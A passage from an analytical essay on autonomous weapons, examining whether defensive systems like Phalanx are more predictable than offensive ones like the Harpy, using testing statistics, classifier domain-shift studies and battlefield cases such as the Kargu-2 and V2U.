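Critics have attacked Jervis's scheme. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railways, the artillery and small arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons. He found that technology only occasionally favours one side, and that leaders' beliefs about the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. A later article, *Is there a meaningful offense-defense balance of technological, geographical, and human factors*, finds instead that the balance does affect how likely and how severe wars are, but argues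 that being able to recognise a dominant defence does not offer a way out of the security dilemma. The Cato Institute goes furthest. Writing about cyber operations, it concludes that the distinction between offence and defence is "entirely empty", noting that the American strategy of "defend forward" sends supposed defenders into the other side's networks to stop attacks before they happen.

"Entirely" is too strong for weapons that shoot things down. A shell falling on a barracks is an attack on it, whatever anyone thinks of the war. Lieber's evidence concerns whether states go to war, which is a separate matter from whether a given shot answers an attack. De Madariaga's objection is harder to answer, but it applies more to weapons than to engagements. The same missile battery can guard a city one day and an advancing column the next, and if it destroys an incoming rocket on both days, both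 engagements are defensive. Calling the battery defensive would be a claim about all its future uses, which its owner decides.

Autonomy makes the balance between offence and defence harder to predict. Kallenborn suggests that defensive machines may be cheaper, since they need not move and can work on ground their owner knows and controls. But drone swarms may overwhelm air defences, and a state that risks fewer of its own soldiers may find it easier to start a war. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda use the case of Taiwan to argue that drones can strengthen an island's defence, but only if it can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine. None of this would help an observer tell a defensive drone from an offensive one, because the same cheap quadcopter can defend a beach or attack across the strait.

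### Fixed or adaptive, defensive or offensive

Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations. "Adaptive" covers only systems that can revise their own criteria, which leaves out frozen classifiers.

| | Defensive: fires at something judged to be attacking | Offensive: seeks out its target |
|---|---|---|
| **Predetermined** | Phalanx | Harpy |
| **Adaptive** | No confirmed system | No confirmed system |

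Weapons that have been in service for decades easily fill the top row. The nearest candidate for the defensive side of the bottom row is the Russian control software for Pantsir batteries, but public accounts do not establish that it rewrites its own rules.

The candidate for an offensive engagement is a battlefield test in Ukraine. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described it to New Scientist in June 2026, two years after it took place (*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The drones followed a preprogrammed route to the area and then switched on an AI mode, according to Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time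 test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, though Tom's Hardware reports that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the ban.

These drones were autonomous and offensive by any standard, though all the reports rely on Kokhanovskyy's account. Nothing in the reports suggests that the drones were adaptive. People chose the area, the route and the instruction, and a drone programmed to destroy everything does not need to revise its list of targets. On the available evidence, the drones belong in the same category as the Harpy, but with a much cruder target profile.

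People who claim that fixed defensive responses are safer than autonomous attack often have in mind an adaptive attacker, a machine that works out for itself what to attack. As the empty row shows, there is no combat record of such a machine to compare with that of the ship guns. The record does allow a comparison between Phalanx and the Harpy, both of which follow rules that people wrote. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of defence versus offence, because the Harpy also spends hours over ground that nobody has checked for bystanders.

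## What predictability means for a weapon

People who call a weapon "predictable" may mean that they know the rule it follows or that they know what will result. Arguments that treat knowing the rule as knowing the result make fixed responses look safer than they are.

### Four overlapping terms

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a system's outputs or effects. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) adopts that study's distinction between technical and operational predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently the system does in use what it did in testing. Operational predictability is how well people can foresee the system's actions and their effects in a real setting.

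An anti-tank mine has high technical predictability because it responds to weight in a field just as it did on the test range, but it has very low operational predictability once ordinary traffic returns to the road.

In the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), reliability means how often a system fails, whereas predictability concerns what the system will do in a particular circumstance. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out that a failure can itself be predictable. If a gun's radar fails in every downpour, the gun is unreliable in a wet climate, but its crew can plan around the weather. A gun that fails once in ten thousand hours for unknown reasons is much more reliable, but its crew cannot predict when it will fail.

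Understandability is how far people can grasp why a system acts as it does. According to UNIDIR's summary of Holland Michel's study, a system should do what people expect, and do it "for intelligible reasons". The reasons matter because testers can try only some of the cases a weapon will meet. An engineer who knows that a gun ignored an airliner because it was flying below the minimum speed, for example, can work out what the gun will do when it detects a faster one. If a classifier ignored the airliner for unknown reasons, the engineer has learned only about that airliner and perhaps others like it. After an incident, investigators who cannot find out why a weapon fired will also struggle to judge whether its crew should have foreseen it.

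The ICRC also distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which a system works, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowing the outcome. It argues that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense because its surroundings trigger it. This applies to the simplest rule-based gun as much as to one that uses a neural network. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. The narrow sense is close to understandability and the broad sense to operational predictability, but neither matches technical predictability. For example, a frozen classifier could perform in the field exactly as it did in trials without anybody knowing how it works.

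Bode and Watts write that a system's behaviour becomes harder to foresee when its task is more complex, its environment is more complex, or more systems interact in the same place. Of these, only the task depends mainly on the weapon. Commanders can therefore make a weapon more predictable without changing its software, by limiting where and for how long they use it. A ship's gun has far fewer chances to behave unexpectedly when its crew switches it on for ten minutes in an empty sea than when they leave it on all night near a busy air route.

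### Following the rule exactly

An autonomous system can produce an effect nobody foresaw without malfunctioning or departing from its program. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) call such results "formally correct (but unwanted)". For them, the question is whether anyone could have foreseen the outcome when the system went into use, not whether it follows logically from how the system works.

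Two neighbouring bases might each have an automatic gun and a few interceptor drones. If an attack drone flies between them, the first base launches an interceptor, which chases it towards the second base. The second base's gun fires at objects whose speed and heading fall within written limits. If the interceptor meets those limits, the gun shoots it down and the attack drone escapes. The interceptor is lost because the two weapons were placed within a few kilometres of each other, even though both did what their designers intended and each might have passed every test that its own base ran.

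*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) warns that hidden interactions of this sort, among the parts of one system or between separate systems, can set off feedback loops. It adds that such effects may be more likely where the systems rely on machine learning. A back-up component added for safety also makes the system more complex and may encourage operators to trust the machine when they ought to question it.

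Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference*, argued that some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current conflicts came from careful human planning, with people in the loop and an AI that "did exactly as asked". Conroy doubted that a focus on predictability would do much to reduce awful outcomes. Predictable should not be taken to mean acceptable, since an army can foresee that its attack will massacre civilians. But predictability still matters for false engagements, which are those that the people responsible did not want, because they can hardly prevent what they cannot foresee.

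### Predictable to whom

Nobody involved with a weapon knows everything that affects what it will do. Its designers know the code and the test results, but not where a crew will take it ten years later or what will be flying there. The operator knows the current settings and can see the radar picture, but may never have learned why the software ranks one track above another. A commander who decides to switch on automatic mode knows the day's plan, and perhaps that friendly aircraft will return at noon, but may know the weapon itself only from a briefing.

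Spazian and colleagues describe human control as the work of a chain of people, including political leaders, technology developers, commanders and operators. A mistake can occur even if each of them understands their own part. Suppose the designers assumed that crews would keep aircraft away from the gun, and the commander assumed that the gun could recognise friendly ones. Their combined knowledge was enough to predict the weapon's behaviour, but neither the designers nor the commander could have predicted it alone.

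In a passage that Bode and Watts quote, the organisation Article 36 asks that operators understand what will fall within a weapon's target profile, including "both intended and unintended objects of attack". By that standard, the operator of a gun that shoots down missiles should know which aircraft, drones or birds would also fit its target profile.

An enemy who can predict how a weapon will behave will use that knowledge against it. If a gun ignores everything below a certain speed, a slow drone may get past it. If it always engages the most imminent threat first, a cheap decoy can draw its fire while a real missile approaches. Radar crews who know that a Harpy dives at transmitters can switch their radars off, though they then can't use them to detect aircraft. The more predictable a weapon is to the enemy, the less its owner can rely on past results. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*,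 Hall (2017), an analyst for the US Joint Staff, found that it is increasingly difficult for operators to predict how a system will perform against an adversary who adapts.

Civilians near an autonomous weapon usually know the least about how it will behave, although they have the most reason to want to know. An airline pilot cannot find out the minimum target speed that a warship's crew has set for its gun. Navies have good reason to keep such settings secret, because publishing them would also help an enemy. A warning to stay twenty kilometres from the ship would make the gun predictable enough for the pilot, provided that the warning arrived and the pilot had somewhere else to fly. But a farmer beside a fixed battery cannot move the farm, and may not know that the battery is in automatic mode.

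### Tests, simulations and service records

Engineers use verification to check whether a new weapon meets its written requirements, and validation to check whether it works as its users intend. A gun that ignores slow objects, as specified, passes verification, but it should fail validation if slow drones have since become the main threat. The more confidently people speak of a fixed rule, the more likely they are to be thinking of verification.

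Live tests give the most direct evidence because they use the real weapon with real radar returns and weather. Testers can run only a few because targets and range time are expensive, and no tester will send an airliner full of passengers past a live gun. A few tests reveal little about rare mistakes. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a common statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. After thirty flawless passes by harmless aircraft, the gun might still fire at one in ten. To show that it fires at fewer than one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 passes without an error.

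Even 3,000 passes would support that figure only for aircraft and conditions like those in the tests. With a hand-written rule, an engineer can examine the rule and pick out cases close to its limits, but this isn't possible with a learned model. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that a small change in the input can produce a chaotic change in the output, and that nobody can test every condition.

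A computer can simulate millions of encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. But a simulation can contain only the objects and conditions that its programmers thought of and modelled well enough. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) states the general difficulty: "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". If every simulated airliner is climbing and every simulated missile is diving, for example, a classifier could score perfectly by separating climbing objects from diving ones, and then misjudge the first airliner to descend towards a runway. Testers therefore have to check the simulation against the world as well as the weapon against the simulation, and find out which features of an object cause the weapon to react.

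Service records come from real conditions, and old weapons have decades of them, but estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how long the weapon ran in autonomous mode and how many potential targets came near it. Outsiders seldom know either figure. The ICRC observes that militaries mostly activate autonomous modes for limited periods. A gun could be aboard ships for thirty years without a false engagement but spend only a hundred hours in automatic mode, with two aircraft coming near in that time. Its record would then be almost no evidence of how it treats aircraft. Near misses are also not always recorded. If a friendly jet turned away just before meeting the gun's criteria, the event would probably not appear in any report, although engineers would especially want to study it.

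A weapon's record also becomes a less reliable guide as its software changes, the enemy gets new missiles, and the sea lane gets more traffic. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts mechanical systems, which typically fail in repeatable ways, with AI, whose failures can depend on context. The past failures of a worn gun barrel are a fair guide to future ones. An AI system such as a classifier may do well in development and then receive kinds of data in a real conflict that it has never processed, so its past failures may be a guide only to the conditions in which it has already served.

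Holland Michel drew a stronger conclusion in a later study of data problems (UNIDIR, 2021), calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". He means that people know a failure will come, but not what it will be. "Unforeseeable" is too strong for a gun like Phalanx, because an engineer can work through its written tests on paper. Conroy cites the close-in ship gun as proof that engineers can make an autonomous weapon highly reliable within a narrow range of behaviour. Holland Michel's description is much closer to the truth for a learned classifier in a crowded sky.

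No weapon needs to be, or could be, perfectly predictable. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* treats predictability as a matter of degree, which one could in theory express as a probability. How high that probability should be is partly a judgement about the mission. Conroy expects commanders with different objectives to disagree about what is predictable enough, and a captain under missile attack will surely accept more risk than one in a friendly port. A single threshold is therefore less useful than a description of where a weapon is likely to fail. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require certification, before a contract is awarded, that sets out where the military can trust a system and under what conditions it is most likely to fail.

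### The same rule under attack and in ordinary traffic

How far a crew can trust the weapon's next alarm depends on both the weapon's error rate and how many of the objects around it are hostile. This is true even when the error rate is correct and does not change. The figures in the following example do not describe any real weapon.

Suppose a system flags 99% of hostile objects and 0.1% of harmless ones. Let *p* be the share of all objects that are hostile, *h* the share of hostile objects that the system flags, and *f* the share of harmless objects that it flags. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

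share of flagged objects that are hostile = (*h* × *p*) / (*h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The top line counts the correct flags, and the bottom line counts all flags, correct and mistaken. The results are easiest to see for a million objects:

| Hostile objects | Hostile objects flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
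| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | about 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 1,000 | about 9% |

The sensors, software and error rates are the same in each row, but how far a crew can trust the same fixed rule depends on the share of objects that are hostile. In a heavy attack, where half the objects are missiles, a crew can trust nearly every flag. In ordinary traffic, where one object in ten thousand is hostile, ten out of eleven flags are mistakes, and a system in automatic mode would fire at every flagged object.

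Even if engineers built a better system, live tests could not show that 99% of its flags were correct when only one object in ten thousand is hostile. Such a system could flag only about one harmless object in a million, and testers would need about three million harmless passes without an error to show that it met this standard. They could get that many only from simulation, which has its own drawbacks.

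Adding a second check is easier. If an independent sensor had the same error rates, and the system fired only when both sensors identified the target as hostile, about 99% of its targets would be hostile even in the last row, while it would miss about 2% of real attackers instead of 1%. These figures hold only if the sensors' errors are independent. Two radars are as likely as one to mistake a friendly jet that flies like a missile for a missile, so a second radar would help much less than calculated. A reply to a friend-or-foe query or a pilot's voice on the radio would be more useful because it draws on different evidence.

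The example also suggests why armies keep automatic mode for times of danger. But the crew has to estimate the share of hostile objects, and may get it wrong. A crew that expects an attack will trust its alarms as if the first row of the table applied, when the third row may apply instead. The error rates may also change, since jamming, damaged aircraft and hurried pilots are all more common in battle than in trials.

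An attack does not reduce a harmless aircraft's chance of being flagged, which is about one in a thousand whether or not missiles are arriving. If a thousand missiles arrive while a thousand harmless aircraft pass the system, the share of correct flags rises to 99.9%. The commander wants to know this share, but it does not measure a passing airliner's risk of being flagged.

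## Whether an incoming threat is easier to judge than a target that must be found

Phalanx and the Harpy both follow fixed rules, so if one is more predictable than the other, the reason must lie elsewhere. People who trust the defensive weapon usually point to its target. A missile heading for a ship, they argue, is easier to judge than a radar or a lorry somewhere beyond the horizon. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

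1. Incoming munitions have few and distinctive profiles.
2. People know the area they are defending, and can survey it and test the weapon there.
3. The approach of an object is itself evidence that it is hostile.
4. An attacking weapon must search unfamiliar places for longer, and objects, civilians and conditions vary more there.

If all this is true, people can foresee what a defensive weapon will do better than what an attacking one will do.

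*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives much the same reasons why guns such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons. These guns stay in one place, their users are beside them, and their targets are projectiles in the sky. This is a concession, because PAX wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons. But the reasons are generalisations about the weapons that armies happen to have built. An engagement can be defensive without meeting any of these conditions, except perhaps that the target is approaching.

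### Missiles are distinctive, drones much less so

Shells, rockets and fast missiles do have distinctive flight profiles. Once a rocket's motor has burnt out, only gravity and the air act on it, so a computer can work out from a short radar track roughly where it will land. No aircraft or bird follows such a path. An anti-ship missile may fly just above the waves at close to the speed of sound, which no airliner does. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that air defence systems generally identify threats by two simple criteria, trajectory and velocity, and that the operating principle had not changed since the Mark 56. If these criteria were still enough after some seventy years, they must separate those munitions from other traffic fairly well.

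Speed and heading work poorly for recognising drones. The Harpy cruises at 185 kilometres an hour, about as fast as a light aircraft, and many small quadcopters fly no faster than a bird. Lowering the minimum speed at which a gun engages targets would catch drones, but light aircraft and birds would qualify too. No minimum speed can separate them, because their speeds overlap. Heading is also less informative, since a drone can circle or take a roundabout route. Incoming munitions therefore range from some of the easiest objects to recognise to some of the hardest.

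Incoming threats that are hard to judge are also becoming more common. Defense One (2025) reports that even smaller adversaries such as Iran can quickly produce ever-larger swarms of drones. This gives defenders a strong reason to extend automatic fire to the targets for which speed and heading are least reliable for identifying threats.

A camera and a learned classifier can use an object's shape instead. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained a standard detection program on one collection of heat images and tried it on others. The program's score, from 0 to 1, was higher if it found more drones and raised fewer false alarms. On three of the collections, programs trained on the same collection scored between 0.685 and 0.747. Programs trained on greyscale images scored less than 0.095 on a fourth collection.

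That drop probably exaggerates the problem for a real base. The fourth collection was harder, as even a program trained on it scored only 0.418. Its images also appear to show temperature in false colours, a difficulty an army can avoid by using one kind of camera throughout. Other failures would be harder to avoid. For example, the program could lose a drone when the camera automatically readjusted its contrast, and then fail to find it again. Weather also matters, and *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) offers a way to measure its effect by rendering the same simulated drone flights in different seasons and weather, so that only the conditions change.

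Many of the errors in the heat-image study were missed drones. A miss leaves the base unprotected, but it doesn't cause the system to shoot anybody down. The crew can reduce misses by lowering the score at which the system fires, but the system will then fire at more objects that are not drones. The classifier gives the crew a better trade-off than a speed limit does, but doesn't remove it, and the best setting for one site may be wrong for another.

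### Known ground under changing traffic

When a battery stays in one place for weeks, its engineers can find out which hills and wind turbines produce false echoes, fly their own aircraft past it and correct the settings. Nobody can run such trials over enemy territory before a war. Kayser and Pletsch add that a user on the spot can notice when circumstances change and switch the weapon off.

The engineers have mostly surveyed the ground, though, and the weapon fires into the air. The flight paths that crews enter into the system are only plans. An airliner may turn to avoid a storm, and a rescue helicopter may take off without a flight plan. Even with a perfect survey of the terrain, a battery may have to deal with an aircraft that nobody expected ten minutes earlier.

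A defensive weapon can also cover a very large area. With a reported range of 250 kilometres, the S-400 can cover about 196,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Great Britain. LOCAAS, the munition that American defence leaders thought too risky to field, would have searched 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres). The comparison is rough, because the S-400 can reach that far only against high-flying targets, and countryside contains more to confuse a sensor than the same area of sky. But the S-400 can still cover more than a thousand times the area LOCAAS would have searched, and no crew can know an area that large well.

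Some defensive weapons are mobile. A tank's active protection system moves with the tank, including down streets nobody has surveyed, and a ship may carry its defenses from open ocean into a crowded strait within a day. Kayser and Pletsch warn that mobility makes an autonomous weapon less predictable because its user cannot tell where and when it will use force. They are discussing newer weapons, but the same applies to a defensive gun on a vehicle.

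Attackers can also know an area well. An airfield has a fence and runways that satellites can photograph every day, and its aircraft are mostly of known types. In June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators selected the targets on their screens, although the drones could continue by themselves if they lost the radio signal. The attack was therefore not fully autonomous, but it shows that an offensive planner can pick a place as bounded and familiar as most defended bases.

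### What an approach proves

Most objects in the world are not heading for a particular ship, so one that is deserves suspicion. How much suspicion depends on a simple ratio:

strength of the evidence = share of hostile objects that approach in this way / share of harmless objects that do

Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that 90% of hostile objects fly straight at their target. In mid-ocean, perhaps one harmless aircraft in a thousand would fly straight at a given ship, so a hostile object is 900 times as likely to do so as a harmless one. Beside a runway, 30% of harmless aircraft may descend towards the battery on their way to land, so a hostile object is only three times as likely to fly towards it. The same radar track can therefore be hundreds of times weaker as evidence in one place than in another. The crew must also consider what share of the objects around it are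 hostile, because if very few are, most alarms can be false even when the evidence is good.

An enemy can deliberately weaken the evidence by choosing when and from which direction to attack. Its drones may arrive along a route that civil aircraft use, or when the defender's own aircraft are returning. It can also send decoys that approach like real weapons but carry no warhead. A defensive system has to work in whatever conditions the enemy picks, while the user of an offensive weapon can often wait for clear weather or an empty road. This advantage makes offensive engagements more predictable, but the four premises leave it out.

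Even a direct approach does not show why an object is coming. A damaged jet with a broken radio may return to base low and fast, and a friendly drone may lose its control signal and drift towards the wrong unit. Patriot batteries did shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

A weapon that hunts a parked lorry usually has no evidence from the target's behaviour, because the lorry isn't doing anything. This gives defence an advantage. But some offensive targets do reveal what they are through their behaviour. A military radar's transmissions show fairly precisely what kind of equipment it is, even though transmitting is not an attack. A light aircraft on course for a base may reveal much less.

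### Recognition on unfamiliar ground

The strongest evidence for trusting defensive weapons more than offensive ones comes from tests of target recognition. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that automatic target recognition, in use since the 1970s, deteriorated rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Learned classifiers have since become far more capable, but a change of setting can still sharply reduce their accuracy.

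*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested how well a neural network recognised vehicles in places where it had not been trained. The network used images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. The images showed 40 models of civilian car, bus, lorry and special vehicle. After training on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, the network identified 96.8% of them correctly in further images of the same places, and 22.8% at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Guessing would have given 2.5%.

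To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles, leaving only the ground around them. The network still named 75.6% of the missing vehicles correctly at the sites where it had trained, but only 6.9% elsewhere, so it had been identifying vehicles partly by their backgrounds. When Shaya blanked out the background instead, the score at the unfamiliar sites rose to 30.8%. Misleading backgrounds therefore explain some of the fall in accuracy, but not most of it. Earlier training on other radar images did not help either. A second network, which had already learnt from about 180,000 of them, relied on backgrounds even more in the standard tests and scored 16.8% at the new sites.

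The radar's downward viewing angle also affected the scores. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, networks averaged 57%, and when it was 45 degrees away, they averaged 26%. Training at more angles did not help when the number of images was held fixed. An attacking drone may have little choice of angle, since it has to approach from wherever the enemy's defences are weakest.

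In another of Shaya's experiments, the network had images of most models from the test angle, but for a few models its closest images were at least 45 degrees away. It recognised those few only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any model from that angle, and it mostly mistook them for the models it did have from the test angle. A weapon whose library covers enemy tanks from every side but local lorries from only a few might similarly tend to mistake lorries for tanks and attack them. This is an inference, since Shaya did not test weapons.

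None of these percentages is a rate of false engagements. Naming one of 40 vehicle models is harder than telling a tank from a bus, and confusing two makes of lorry does no harm if neither is a target. The more worrying result is that the score of 96.8% at the training sites did not predict the scores at the others. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the images, describes reliable recognition under varying conditions as a critical research problem.

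A change of setting can mean several things, and better sensors help with only some of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates them:

- In a covariate shift, the objects look different, perhaps because the light has changed. Camouflage has this effect. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) explains that foliage and netting generally left vehicles visible in close-up photographs, but hid the details that distinguish similar types.
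- In a label shift, each kind of object looks the same but the mix changes, as when a weapon moves from a training area to a road full of civilian cars.
- In a concept shift, the same appearance comes to mean something else. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* considers armoured vehicles and howitzers easy for a drone to recognise. But troops on both sides often travel in civilian vehicles, and a drone could hardly identify those as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in.

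No camera can distinguish the soldiers' car from a civilian's, because it is an ordinary car. Defences face the same difficulty when both armies fly the same commercial quadcopter. A base's classifier might then identify the quadcopter's model perfectly without determining which army is flying it.

Attackers usually have poorer data about their targets than defenders have about their own surroundings. A base commander, for example, can record friendly aircraft every day. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study of American plans, argues that intelligence from Chinese military exercises is not enough to train autonomous weapons for a large war, so engineers would have to add artificial data.

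The premise is weaker on time. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that a newer version of the Harpy can fly for nine hours. That is a long search, but a city's air defences may stand ready every night of a war. The number of mistakes depends on how many harmless objects pass within range of the sensors while the weapon is free to fire. A drone can encounter more of them in an hour over a town than a ship's gun does in a month at sea, and an air-defence battery near an airport can encounter more than either.

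### The Harpy, the Kargu-2 and the V2U

None of the best-known combat cases shows how often attacking weapons select the wrong target, and it is often unclear whether the weapon selected the target itself.

The Harpy can find and attack radars by itself, but CEPA, a think tank in Washington, calls it predictable because an operator sets the area and radio frequencies in advance and the weapon cannot change them. But its crew cannot predict the result of an attack without also knowing which transmitters are in the area and what is next to them. CEPA accepts that bystanders could still be at risk.

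The Harpy looks for radar, which gives it a great advantage over weapons that look for vehicles or people. In an interview reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, the security consultant Kallenborn explains that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but an image classifier might mistake the child for a soldier. A fixed offensive rule can therefore exclude most civilians if it responds to something civilians rarely have.

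The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge. A 2021 report by the United Nations panel on Libya said that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops in 2020. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". Because of the word "or", the first passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 hit anyone, and the second describes only how the weapons were programmed. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report doesn't say for certain that such systems killed people.

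Turkey denies the account. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir insists that the armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. An engineer who had worked on the drone told CEPA that it was not programmed to attack without human supervision. Both men had an interest in saying so, and the manufacturer has advertised machine learning for use against vehicles and people. But the panel offered no evidence that would settle the matter, and wreckage might not settle it either because, according to Kallenborn, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is working autonomously. The Libyan case therefore provides little evidence of how reliably such weapons choose targets.

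The evidence about Russia's V2U is better, though people often conflate the separate claims about it. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate announced in June 2025 that the drone could use artificial intelligence to search for and select targets. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the directorate also found a router and a Ukrainian SIM card inside, which let an operator fly the drone manually over the mobile network. It did not address whether the drones could cooperate as a swarm.

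Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has examined recovered drones, reported a swarm attack on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. By his account, seven V2Us apparently noticed vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. Long War Journal offers two explanations, if the targets were civilian and the drones did identify them. The software may have been unable to distinguish military from civilian targets, or the Russians may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because Ukrainian troops use them. The second explanation would make the attack predictable to the drones' owners, since they intended it, but the first would mean the drones did something their owners may not have wanted.

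A third possibility is that operators were involved. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* treats the attack as evidence that the drones selected their own targets, but it also reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems and that only those recovered in October and November had none. The attack took place in May, so an operator could probably still have steered the drones. The missing modems are much better evidence that the later drones selected their own targets, because nobody could have chosen those targets in flight. Even so, a drone without a modem could fly to coordinates that its crew had entered. CSIS says Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems about right.

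Recognition can fail even after a person has chosen the right target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. One video doesn't show how often this happens, and the software has probably changed since.

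### A radar hunter at sea and a battery beside an air route

Being defensive does not in itself make a weapon predictable, because an offensive engagement can be easier to foresee than a comparable defensive one. For example, a crew might send a weapon that attacks only one kind of warship radar to a patch of sea for three hours, just after patrol aircraft have found the area almost empty. Its targets would be easier to foresee than those of an air defence battery left in automatic mode beside a busy civil air route because its commander expects drones.

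If each harmless object has the same independent chance *f* of setting off the weapon, and *n* such objects come within its reach, then:

chance of at least one false engagement = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

These figures are invented and chosen to favour the battery. It misjudges 0.1% of harmless aircraft, while the radar hunter misjudges 5% of harmless ships.

| | Quiet setting | Busy setting |
|---|---|---|
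| **Battery** | 2 aircraft: 0.2% | 400 aircraft: 33% |
| **Radar hunter** | 2 ships: about 10% | 60 ships: about 95% |

The battery beside the air route is more than three times as likely to make a mistake as the radar hunter over the quiet sea. If the commander closes the airspace and only two aircraft stray into it, the battery becomes by far the safer of the two. In a busy strait, the radar hunter would be almost certain to hit the wrong ship. The battery is better at recognition in every case, but whether it is less risky depends on where and when people use it.

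Real errors would cluster rather than occur independently, because if one merchant ship's radar resembles the target's, so will the radar on every ship with the same model. Ships can also enter an area that was empty when the search began. A merchant ship at 15 knots covers 45 nautical miles in three hours, so the crew would need to know that no ship was within that distance of the area's edge at the start. Even a correct radar match doesn't establish who owns the ship, since a neutral navy may have bought the same radar as the enemy.

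The engagement in this example is predictable because patrol aircraft have already searched the sea, so people have checked what else is there. A defender of the original argument could object that the weapon therefore hardly has to find its target in unfamiliar surroundings. This is largely right, but the defender would then be accepting that predictability depends on checking the area, which people can do for some attacks and fail to do for some defences. The engagement is still offensive, since the warship need not be attacking anyone.

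### Target type and setting

The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile also recognises targets it has been sent to find. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that its operators turn photographs of ships into a library of silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models, which the missile uses to determine a ship's class. The manufacturer, Kongsberg, says the probability of an accidental attack on a civilian ship is close to zero. A manufacturer's assurance is weak evidence, but a warship's outline against open water is plausibly easier to recognise than a small drone's against trees. CEPA expects autonomous attacks to remain confined to cases with reliable training data and a simple distinction between military and civilian targets. Its examples include attacks on air defences and combat between aircraft.

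The Belfer Center's two scenarios for a war over Taiwan show how much the type of target can matter, even in the same waters. An invasion fleet would consist largely of warships and transports. In a blockade, China would rely on its coast guard, maritime safety agency and maritime militia, operating among ordinary merchant traffic. The authors think American leaders would be unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a blockade, except perhaps as advanced mines or to gather intelligence, because of the risk of escalation and the opacity of the software. The blockading vessels would also be much harder to classify than an invasion fleet, however good the weapon.

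The setting also matters to writers who otherwise disagree about regulation. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) rejects blanket bans on autonomous weapons but accepts that the law limits when, where and how armies may use them. The ICRC wants some of these weapons banned, and in 2021 it proposed limiting the rest by type of target, duration, area and the presence of civilians. Neither position depends on whether an engagement is defensive.

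The effect of defence alone is easier to see when the target and setting stay the same. An army might use one model of interceptor drone in two ways. At a base, it launches the interceptor at drones heading for the base. A few kilometres away, over similar fields, it sends the interceptor to hunt any enemy drone in the air, including those on reconnaissance. Both uses rely on the same classifier, which could mistake the same birds and light aircraft for drones. The only difference is that the crew at the base knows the object is flying towards it. This is useful evidence of a threat over empty fields, but very weak evidence if the base lies at the end of a runway, where ordinary aircraft also fly towards it.

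## Whether defensive mistakes do less harm and can be stopped sooner

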